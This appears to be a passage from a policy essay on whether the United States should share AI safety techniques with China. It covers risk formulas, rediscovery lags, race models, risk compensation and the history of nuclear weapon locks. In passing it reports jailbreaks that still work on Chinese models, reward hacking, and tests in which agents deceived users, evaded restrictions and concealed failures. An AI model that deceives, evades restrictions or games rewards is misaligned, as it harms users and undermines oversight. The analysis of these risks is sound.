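risk removed = (1 − *k*) × *a* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *T*

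where *k* is the chance that the rival already has the technique, *a* is the chance that it adopts it, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the monthly accident risks without and with it, and *T* is the rediscovery time in months. In this example,

1 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) × 8 = 0.4 percentage points

(The exact figure is slightly lower. The chance of at least one accident in eight months is 1 − 0.996⁸ = 3.16% without the technique and 1 − 0.997⁸ = 2.37% with it, and half the difference is 0.39 points.) The benefit stops after eight months because by then the rival would have found the technique on its own and been just as likely to adopt it.

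Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on each of them.

| Assumption changed | Risk removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| Rediscovery takes 2 months | 0.1 |
| Rediscovery takes 16 months | 0.8 |
| There is a 50% chance that the rival already has the technique | 0.2 |
| The rival is 90% likely to adopt it | 0.7 |
| For the first 4 months the rival's systems are too weak to cause such an accident | 0.2 |

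The sharer has to weigh this benefit against any loss of its lead. If the technique also makes the rival's models slightly more capable, an American lead of five months might shrink to four and a half. That loss also lasts eight months, because by then the rival would have caught up by the same amount anyway. No formula converts half a month of lead into percentage points of accident risk, so the government has to value the lost lead separately.

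If the rival adopts the technique, the sharing government avoids 0.8 percentage points of accident risk and gives up half a month of lead. If the rival ignores it, the government gains and loses nothing. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if the government thinks that having half a month less lead for eight months is less than 0.8% as bad as the accident. A government worried about a day-long failure of a payment system may decide against sharing, while one worried about an engineered epidemic will probably decide in favour.

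How long a rival would take to rediscover a technique affects how much the decision to share matters, but not which choice is better. People who want to share often argue that the rival would find the technique anyway. In the example, if rediscovery took two months instead of eight, the sharer would lose its half-month of lead for only a quarter as long, but sharing would also remove only a quarter as much risk, so the balance would stay the same. People who oppose sharing because the rival would otherwise need years to catch up face the same problem, since the rival would also spend those years without the protection.

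The balance can shift if one effect lasts longer than the other. A laboratory might use eight months with a better model to win customers it then keeps, or to build its next model sooner, but the harm from an accident can be just as permanent. The rival could also use only part of what it receives. For instance, it might train its models on a set of dangerous-capability tests but never use those tests to check the models, in which case sharing would make the rival more capable without making its models safer.

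### How long rediscovery takes

Nobody appears to have measured how long Chinese laboratories take to rediscover unpublished American safety techniques. The nearest substitute is the time they take to match American models. Analysts usually estimate this by comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which only their developers can run. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the comparison roughly indicates the gap between the countries.

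In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability. Its previous estimate was three months and about 7 points. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The margins of error are wide (148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini). Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the lag looks about twice as long when measured by OpenAI's own progress.

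The lag may be longer for particular skills. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports that China's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

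UK AISI treats its simulated-network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also warns that the comparison with early 2026 models cannot show how soon open models will match the larger jump two American models made that April. In October, GLM-5.2's successor was six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

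All these figures depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, notes that both Epoch AI and the US government's testing centre run models in a simple standard setup rather than in the coding tools that developers train them to use. The lag is therefore plausibly about three to ten months.

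Rediscovery time could be shorter than the lag between American and Chinese models, because a laboratory can know exactly how an American model works and still lack the chips to match it. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese industry that is building around its shortage of computing power. If that shortage accounts for much of the lag, Chinese engineers may learn techniques well before their models catch up. For example, OpenAI had not published how it trained its reasoning model o1, but within months DeepSeek had R1, which by Epoch AI's account rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

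Rediscovery could also take longer than the lag. Every laboratory was trying to build a reasoning model, and o1 had shown that it was possible. A method for making an agent report its own mistakes may attract much less effort, and outsiders may not even notice that a competitor has one. Rivals probably rediscover commercially valuable techniques soonest. If so, a state that shares a technique with large spillover gives up only a brief lead, while a precaution that nobody will pay for could remain unknown to the rival for years. This is only a tendency, since most companies did not adopt RLHF, a published and very profitable method, until ChatGPT succeeded.

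### Getting the technique without being given it

A rival can also obtain some of a technique's effects by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. On September 8, 2026, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that China called the accusation "groundless".

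If the accusation is true, withholding a technique protects less than it seems to. Suppose an American company trains an agent to stop and ask before it uses a tool outside its instructions. Once the agent is on sale, anyone who collects thousands of transcripts of it doing this can train another model to imitate it. The copy may behave well in ordinary cases but fail in rare ones that the transcripts do not cover. The imitator would also not know how the company had rewarded the agent, so it could not easily extend the method to a new kind of tool.

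Distillation works less well for techniques that leave no trace in a model's answers. Customers never see an interpretability tool that engineers use to inspect a model before release, or software that confines an agent during training. Withholding these techniques therefore has more effect on both the rival's safety and its capability. Distillation may also partly explain why measured lags are short. If American companies became better at preventing it, Chinese models might take longer to catch up, and past lags would be a poor guide to future ones.

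### What Chinese researchers already know

Chinese researchers publish much more on AI safety than they used to. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models. It counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

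The count makes it more likely that someone in China already knows a given technique, but it does not measure quality. A Chinese team may also have published a result that no company uses, especially since the research groups are concentrated at universities. In January 2025, RAND wrote that the United States "quite clearly leads" in technical safety, but much of the growth in Chinese research came after that.

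The chance that China already has a technique also varies by subject. In 2024 Concordia AI found strong Chinese work on robustness, including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Chinese researchers had moved on from improving reinforcement learning from human feedback to problems such as aligning several agents at once. They were doing less work on interpreting the computations inside advanced models. If that is still true, China would learn most from American interpretability research, where spillover is also hardest to foresee.

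### Knowledge or incentive

Handing over a technique reduces accidents only if the rival's developers use it. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. The record looks worse in a count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 and found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine had a result available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

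The two findings are compatible because Concordia AI's five include any developer that reported even one result in a year, however many other models it released without one. Both findings measure only what companies publish, and SemiAnalysis accepts that companies may have tested models privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an American developer that allegedly skipped transparency reports it was required to publish.

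There is better evidence that some developers have not used knowledge they could easily get. In late 2025 the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba with a simple jailbreak. People had used the same trick on ChatGPT three years earlier, and OpenAI had long since blocked it. The Chinese models still gave dangerous instructions, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. These were informal tests of a few models, but the weakness was already public, so sending those companies a paper about it would have achieved nothing.

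Chinese developers also write openly about some of the problems that American ones face. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville notes that Chinese technical papers discuss reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Alibaba's Qwen team calls it an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal. But many companies withhold details of their internal safety tests. Chinese law requires them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and Colville observes that American law does not guarantee public disclosure either.

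A company has more reason to adopt a safety technique if regulators or customers demand it. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require more testing as a model becomes more capable. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's network of safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is not set up to test the most advanced models itself. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A company that shares this view has little reason to pay for a technique that prevents loss of control.

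The incentives seem to be changing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists several steps from autumn 2026, including a staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, and limits on cyber offence in Kimi. In November, Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reported that Fangcun had found DeepSeek's version 4.1 much safer than earlier models and close to leading closed models in several areas, though it still sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. Global Times is a state newspaper and Fangcun sells safety services, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

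Experience in other industries suggests that China can adopt safety practices thoroughly when it has reason to. Schmidt Sciences quotes Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied nuclear safety cooperation, on China's "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. Both technologies originated abroad, so much of the early safety knowledge presumably did too. But AI companies may have less incentive to adopt such practices than airlines, which lose passengers and answer to a regulator after a crash, because a company whose AI agent escapes may never have to tell anyone.

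If incentives are the main obstacle, a state that wants to prevent accidents should prefer to share techniques that are cheap and easy to adopt. These will often have some spillover, because a company is more willing to use a safety method that also improves its product. Suppose the technique in the invented example had no effect on capability, and the rival were only 20% likely to adopt it. Sharing it would remove 0.16 points of risk. A version that also made the models more useful might have a 90% chance of adoption and remove 0.72 points. A government that refused to share anything with spillover could end up offering only techniques that its rival does not adopt.

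### What papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A paper on training agents to stay within their limits might give the reward formula and the number of examples. It is less likely to explain how the engineers noticed that the agent had started asking permission just to collect rewards, or which of their first 20 attempts failed and why. A team that has only the paper would have to learn these things itself.

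Publishing therefore shortens the time a rival needs but does not eliminate it. In the invented example, suppose a team with the paper would still need three of the eight months to make the technique work. Publishing would save five months and remove 0.25 points of risk. Sending engineers to help might save all eight months and remove 0.4 points. However, engineers who work alongside a rival's staff for weeks will probably teach them other things too, such as how to keep a large training run stable. The extra 0.15-point reduction in risk would come with spillover that testing the technique itself could not measure.

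Sending engineers also requires trust, which Ding thinks scientists build through close technical cooperation (Asia Experts Forum, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*). The history of permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, supports him. According to RAND, earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped the two countries cooperate on these locks, while a lack of such contact hindered American cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

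Tacit knowledge also makes withholding more effective. If a competent team needs months to reproduce a method even from a full description, a leaked summary gives away less than officials may fear. But the same delay makes a published safety technique less useful in an emergency, when the rival would need it to work within days.

### What a lead of months is worth

RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques eventually, but argues that a lead of only a few months could still matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. OpenAI's models gained about one point a month on Epoch AI's scores between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a four-month lead amounted to about four points. If AI systems took over much of the research and progress became five times as fast, the same lead would be about 20 points, roughly the gap between the November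 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released a year later. This assumes that the rival would still be four months behind, but it might catch up sooner if it automated its own research.

People also value the lead for different reasons. In a September 2026 essay that called for slower development, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". UK AISI gives a reason that applies to any rival. While only closed models have a new hacking skill, defenders can use them to find and repair flaws before the skill appears in open models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. A technique that shortened the gap between closed and open models from six months to five would leave defenders one month less for repairs.

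The usual reply is that a state that withholds safety knowledge remains exposed to its rival's accidents. Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that China will have very powerful AI whatever the United States does, because it has enough skilled engineers and American controls can only delay its access to computing power. Since such systems could endanger people everywhere, Brundage and Werner want the United States to cooperate on safety while it continues to compete. They don't propose sharing all safety research, because they think safety and capability are too intertwined for a simple rule.

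Faster progress strengthens this reply as much as it strengthens RAND's argument. If four months bring 20 points of new capability instead of 4 points, a rival without the technique will run much more powerful systems in the months before it finds a safeguard. Its monthly accident risk could then be far above the 0.4% in the example. A government that values its lead more because it expects AI to improve very quickly should also raise its estimate of the damage a rival's unsafe systems could do.

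The lag offers a partial solution. If only systems at the current American level can cause a certain kind of accident, a rival four months behind doesn't yet need the technique that prevents it. The United States could keep the technique for most of those four months, then share it early enough for the rival's engineers to make it work before their systems become dangerous. This would extend the American lead with little or no loss of safety. But the United States would need to know how capable the rival's unreleased models are, and to be right that the rival's current models are harmless. The second condition is already doubtful. In October 2026 Reuters reported tests in which Chinese agents deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures, according to The Indian Express.

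## Can sharing raise the risk even when nothing spills over?

Sharing a safety technique can lead to more accidents even if it adds nothing to a rival's capabilities. If each use of an AI system becomes less dangerous, the rival may use the system more often or switch to a more dangerous one. Economists call this response to safety measures risk compensation. For example, a cyclist may ride faster because she is wearing a helmet.

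### When safer systems cause more accidents

Suppose a rival's AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each time the rival deploys it, and a shared technique halves this to 5%. If the rival deploys the system once either way, the expected number of disasters falls from 0.10 to 0.05. But the rival may now feel confident enough to deploy it three times:

expected disasters = deployments × chance of disaster per deployment = 3 × 0.05 = 0.15

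Sharing has then made things worse. The chance of at least one disaster also rises, from 10% to 14%, since 1 − 0.95³ = 0.14. Sharing helps here only if the number of deployments less than doubles. In general, if the chance of disaster per deployment falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the number of deployments must grow by a factor of less than *p*₀/*p*₁.

When a technique reduces risk only slightly, it doesn't take much extra use to cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, a technique cut a rival's monthly accident risk from 0.4% to 0.3%, assuming the rival went on using its systems as before. If it used them a third more, the benefit would disappear.

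The use of AI can also grow much faster than cycling or driving, because a driver has limited hours in the day, while a company with spare chips can start thousands of extra copies of an agent in an afternoon. The change is greatest when a developer has been withholding a system entirely, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. An unreleased model causes no accidents among customers, so a fix that gets it released will probably add some, unless customers were using something worse.

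A developer that responds in this way may be acting sensibly, since more use also brings more benefits, but other people bear much of the harm. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that developers who do not bear all the harm from a misaligned system may spend less on safety and more on performance, to improve their chance of being first. A state has the same incentive if the harm from its accidents would spread beyond its borders.

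The rival may also overestimate how much the technique helps. Suppose it cuts the chance of disaster per deployment from 10% to 8%, but the rival believes it has halved the chance and goes from one deployment to two. The expected number of disasters rises from 0.10 to 0.16, though the rival thinks it has stayed the same.

### A race in which cheaper safety always helps

Competition affects how much extra risk a rival will take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

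A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the version in which no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

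*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams and the same enmity of 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues do not model a shared safety technique, but a small change to their formula can represent one. Suppose a technique halves the amount that safety subtracts from every team's score, so that the score is *c* − *s*/2. Doubling every score leaves the order of the teams unchanged and gives 2*c* − *s*, the score in the original race with capabilities up to 2μ. Each team therefore chooses twice as much safety, up to the maximum. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster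 falls from 50% to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues find that a higher μ reduces the risk whatever the teams know about one another, so in their model it always helps if safety precautions slow teams down less. This result depends on the assumption that every team is trying to build the same AI, worth the same to whoever builds it, so a team can't use a safety technique to attempt something more powerful and more dangerous.

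### A race in which it can backfire

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, it can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. More powerful versions are more likely to win. But below level 3, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs a higher risk of disaster than one that deploys a weaker version, which it understands better. Each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it safely, which gives both sides a reason to wait.

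A disaster costs both states 1. If there is none, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses *e*, which again measures enmity. Since *e* is less than 1, each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader starts at level 2, and its rival starts at level 1. Each state has a 25% chance of moving up each period, and a level-2 state that deploys a level-1 version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Solving the model with these settings gives roughly these results.

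| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy a weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both deploy their most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 17% |
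| 6% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 6% |

In this example, a technique that cut the risk per deployment from 25% to 16% would make a disaster about four times as likely. Both states prefer to wait for safer technology when the risk is 25%, but at 16% they consider the chance of winning immediately worth the danger, and each has more reason to hurry because the other is hurrying. Once both are deploying their most powerful versions, further improvements reduce the risk because the states can no longer respond by acting less cautiously. But even a cut to 6% leaves the race slightly more dangerous than it was at the start.

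Higher enmity makes sharing safer in one respect. Bitter rivals will deploy powerful versions of AI even when the risk is high, so a safety improvement is less likely to tempt them to deploy ones they would otherwise have avoided. States on better terms are more cautious, so a technique has to be more effective before sharing it reduces the total risk. In the model, however, greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

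Stafford and colleagues draw two lessons for researchers. It may sometimes be better to hold back a small improvement until further work makes a large reduction in risk possible. Researchers could work on the safety of a less powerful version of a technology, so that states use it instead of a more dangerous one. Their example is autonomous weapons. Armed forces have hesitated to let these weapons act without a human decision, for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis. A technique that prevented half of these mistakes might persuade a general to remove the human from the decision even though the other half remained.

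In the model, differential advance can also reduce the danger. A laggard may gamble recklessly while behind and become more careful once it has caught up, if enmity is high and its existing technology gives it a fair chance of winning. With moderate enmity, or a laggard too weak to compete, the danger usually rises as the gap closes. A sharing state would need to know which kind of rival it faces to judge whether a smaller lead would make it less safe.

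Stafford and colleagues find broadly the same patterns with more than two states, and also when even level 3 carries some danger. But each state in the model knows the exact risks and what the other knows, and the results describe the least dangerous way the two could reasonably behave. The percentages show how a safety improvement could backfire, but not how likely that is between the United States and China.

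### How likely is a complete reversal?

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to AI companies. Each company chooses how much performance to pursue and how much safety to give up for it. A safety breakthrough makes a system of a given performance safer, but it also allows a company to pursue more performance at the old level of risk. If its competitors do this, the company has to follow or lose business. Competition can therefore cancel out the whole safety gain, leaving AI systems more capable and as dangerous as before.

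This changes if companies are already close to the highest performance they can reach at a reasonable cost. They then cannot turn extra safety into extra performance, so the safety gain remains. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that safety research may be most useful to companies that care little about safety, because they are already building the most powerful systems they can. Among more careful companies, only large improvements are guaranteed to help. If the technique also raises the highest performance within reach, even a reckless company may take more risk, though the increase would probably be smaller than for a careful company.

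Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, thinks that in practice a breakthrough is "highly unlikely" to leave the total risk higher than before. In the model, this happens only if the technique works at every level of performance and performance affects who wins the competition in a particular way. The danger looks greater in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, partly because states there choose between a few distinct versions, and a small change in risk can make them jump to a much more powerful one. Some real decisions are like this, such as whether to let a weapon fire without human approval, but others allow small adjustments, such as how many agents to run. Most techniques seem more likely to lose part of their safety gain than to raise the total risk.

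Some models leave out risk compensation or the restraint it would remove. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* separates safety techniques from a developer's safety budget, the amount of usefulness the developer will give up for safety. If the budget stays fixed, a better technique provides more safety for the same loss of usefulness. Risk compensation cuts that budget, so Redwood's simple version fits a developer whose budget is set by law better than one free to reduce it.

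*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a bleaker reason to expect sharing to help. In its model of a race to AGI, the fear of coming second can make developers deploy early, however large the possible catastrophe. A state behaving this way would already be taking all the risk it could, so a safety technique from a rival would give it little reason to take more. But China's staged release of GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that developers in both countries still hold some systems back. Even a small safety improvement could weaken that restraint, which is worth protecting.

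### What an exchange reveals

A rival also learns something from a shared technique about how advanced the sharer is, which can change the risk even if the rival never uses the technique. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows its rival's. The risk rises in the model because a team that learns its rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead.

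In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find, more encouragingly, that when states already know their own strength, the race is usually safer if they also know each other's. Two states cut safety sharply if they learn they are close in strength, but they compete less if they learn they are far apart, and the second effect usually outweighs the first. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume an extreme case of this, in which the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead.

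Overestimating a rival is dangerous too, because a state may then put too much into capability and too little into safety. An exchange that corrected an exaggerated fear of China's progress could make American developers more careful. But an exchange that showed China was a month behind might make them less careful, especially if they think that whoever builds a superintelligent system first will dominate the world.

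Cooperation may also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology and discoveries to build trust. In their example with two teams, halving enmity removed as much risk as halving how much safety work slows a team down. Sharing a technique could therefore be worthwhile even if few of the rival's developers adopt it, as long as the rival sees the sharing as a goodwill gesture. Washington can't assume that China would see it that way, because some Chinese commentators suspect that American interest in AI safety is an attempt to hold China back.

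### The locks on nuclear weapons

No one has tested these models against a real AI race between states. The closest historical comparison is permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons until the operator enters a secret code. The operator would receive the code only in a crisis.

The locks addressed a problem that the United States had partly created. President Eisenhower had authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, because they might be unable to reach him in time. Stafford and colleagues recount that he knew this raised the risk that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war. A lock reduces that risk and makes a stolen weapon much harder to use. But the code may arrive too late for the weapon to be used when it is needed, a drawback much like an alignment tax.

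The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union, its most dangerous enemy, but later held back from helping China and Pakistan, with which it was on better terms, so hostility alone can't explain its choices. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) looks instead at how complex the technology was and how well American experts and their foreign counterparts knew each other.

The early locks were so simple that a competent engineer who understood the idea of a coded switch could design one without seeing an American bomb. Soviet engineers could therefore fit their own locks, and neither side had to trust the other's equipment. Earlier contact between the two countries' experts also made the conversation easier to start.

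By the time China asked for help in the 1990s, the locks on American nuclear weapons had become much more complex. Engineers had built them into the warhead's electronics so that a thief could not simply bypass them. A useful explanation could have revealed a good deal about the warhead itself, and the Clinton administration refused. American weapons scientists also had less experience working with Chinese scientists than with Soviet ones.

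Such contact can develop later and then weaken again. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes work between Stanford University and Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, including on protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. The work drew on long relationships between scientists in the two countries. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, but experts still met at the centre unofficially in July 2026. These efforts mostly concern guarding nuclear material, which requires far less knowledge of warheads than a modern lock does.

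Pakistan's case comes closest to risk compensation. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, American officials worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The United States provided training and equipment to help guard the arsenal but withheld the locks. The technology was complex, and contact between the two countries' experts was limited. Pakistani officers also had reason to suspect that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

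Ding describes another American fear, that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had the locks. Outside experts generally believed Pakistan stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Separate storage makes theft or a hasty launch harder, but it also slows a response to an attack. With reliable locks, Pakistan's generals might have felt safe enough to keep complete weapons ready for use.

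Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of unauthorised use is 1 in 10,000 for a weapon in storage, 1 in 100 for a ready weapon without a lock, and 1 in 1,000 for a ready weapon with one. If Pakistan was going to make its weapons ready anyway, the lock would cut the risk to a tenth. If the lock persuaded Pakistan to make them ready, the risk would rise tenfold. In both cases the lock works and adds nothing to the weapon's explosive power.

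American choices roughly fit what the race models would recommend. The Soviet Union was determined to build a large arsenal, so locks were unlikely to affect how many weapons it built. Pakistan was showing restraint that it could abandon. But Ding explains the American choices mainly by complexity and trust, and the fear about readiness seems to have been one objection among several. Nobody can say whether that fear was justified, because the United States never gave Pakistan the locks. It is also hard to know whether Soviet leaders kept more weapons ready because they trusted their own locks.

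### How far the comparison holds

Engineers can add a lock to a bomb or remove it without changing how destructive the bomb is. Many AI safety techniques, however, change the system itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, adjusts the same parameters that a model uses to write code or plan an operation, so a developer can't easily make the model safer without also making it more useful.

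Some AI safety measures are closer to locks. Software that confines an agent to certain files and websites doesn't change the model's parameters, and neither does a rule that a second person must approve any payment. Such measures are often simple enough to explain without describing the model, as with the early locks. But more complex AI techniques can be harder to share, as with locks in the 1990s, if the recipient needs to see how the sharer's own systems work.

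Separable safety measures can still encourage a rival to take more risks, even though they add no capability and so seem the safest to share. A device that had no effect on the yield of Pakistan's nuclear weapons might have made Pakistan more willing to use them, and a company with excellent containment software might let its agents handle tasks that it now reserves for people. A government that screened a technique only for capability spillover would miss this risk.

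Risk compensation could also be stronger with AI than with nuclear weapons. States keep nuclear weapons in the hope of never using them, and each new warhead takes scarce material and years of work. Companies earn money every time a customer uses an AI agent, and armed forces would use agents for everyday work as well as for war. Once a safety technique removes the main reason for caution, use could grow quickly until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits it. China's shortage of advanced chips may therefore reduce the danger of sharing with it, because Chinese developers could not expand deployment as freely as American developers could.

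A lock is also easier to test than an AI agent. Engineers can try to defeat a lock and learn fairly well how it fails. An agent's safety depends on what it does across an enormous range of situations, many of which testers will not have thought of, so a rival could easily believe that a safety technique works better than it does. A state that shares a technique should therefore include its test results, particularly the failures. Doing so reveals some information about the state's own systems, but it gives the recipient less reason to be overconfident.

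The sharer can also ask for restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Each side keeps to the bargain because it would lose by breaking it. But if technological leadership is very valuable, the two can avoid a race only when the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

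The United States could in principle have offered Pakistan locks for its nuclear warheads on condition that it kept them in storage. It could similarly offer China a containment method on condition that Chinese companies kept requiring human approval for certain AI actions. Both promises would be hard to check. American satellites might have detected Pakistani missiles leaving their bases, but they can't show whether people at a Chinese company are still approving an AI agent's actions.

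## What does the review of dangerous biological research show?

Since 2012 the United States has had formal rules for reviewing dual-use biology, which is research that can be used to help or to harm. Biologists have therefore had years of practice judging in advance whether work is too dangerous to pass on, which governments are only starting to consider doing for AI safety research. Biologists also have the easier task, because they can often name the germ and the effect that worry them. Even so, experienced reviewers disagree widely about the same projects, and in the best-known case they stepped in after the experiments were over.

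### From the scientist to the funder

The rules of 2014 relied on two lists, one of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and one of seven types of experiment. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, explain that institutions had to check federally funded projects against both. Highly pathogenic bird flu was on the first list, for example, so an experiment to make it spread more easily needed a review, which worked like this:

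1. The lead scientist flagged the project.
2. A committee of at least five people at the university or company assessed the risks and wrote a plan to reduce them.
3. The agency paying for the research reviewed the plan and decided whether to approve it.

In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added another level of review for research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are highly contagious and deadly germs that scientists have made more contagious or deadly. If a funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that proposed research would create, transfer or use one, it had to send the proposal to a group of experts from across the department. The group considered eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question. It then made a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

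The approach goes back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Research Council report usually called the Fink report after its chairman. It described "experiments of concern" that deserved review before anyone conducted or published them. On its recommendation, the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) that year to advise on such research. In 2005, three large British funders began checking grant applications for research that could be misused. But *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that little was published about how such assessments worked in practice.

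### The bird-flu papers

In October 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to journals, according to a press statement from the NSABB (2012). Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. Each team had made H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, so the papers were a valuable warning of a possible pandemic, but they also explained how to make such a virus.

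The board reviewed the papers that autumn. In December it recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out details that could help someone create a dangerous virus, as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported.

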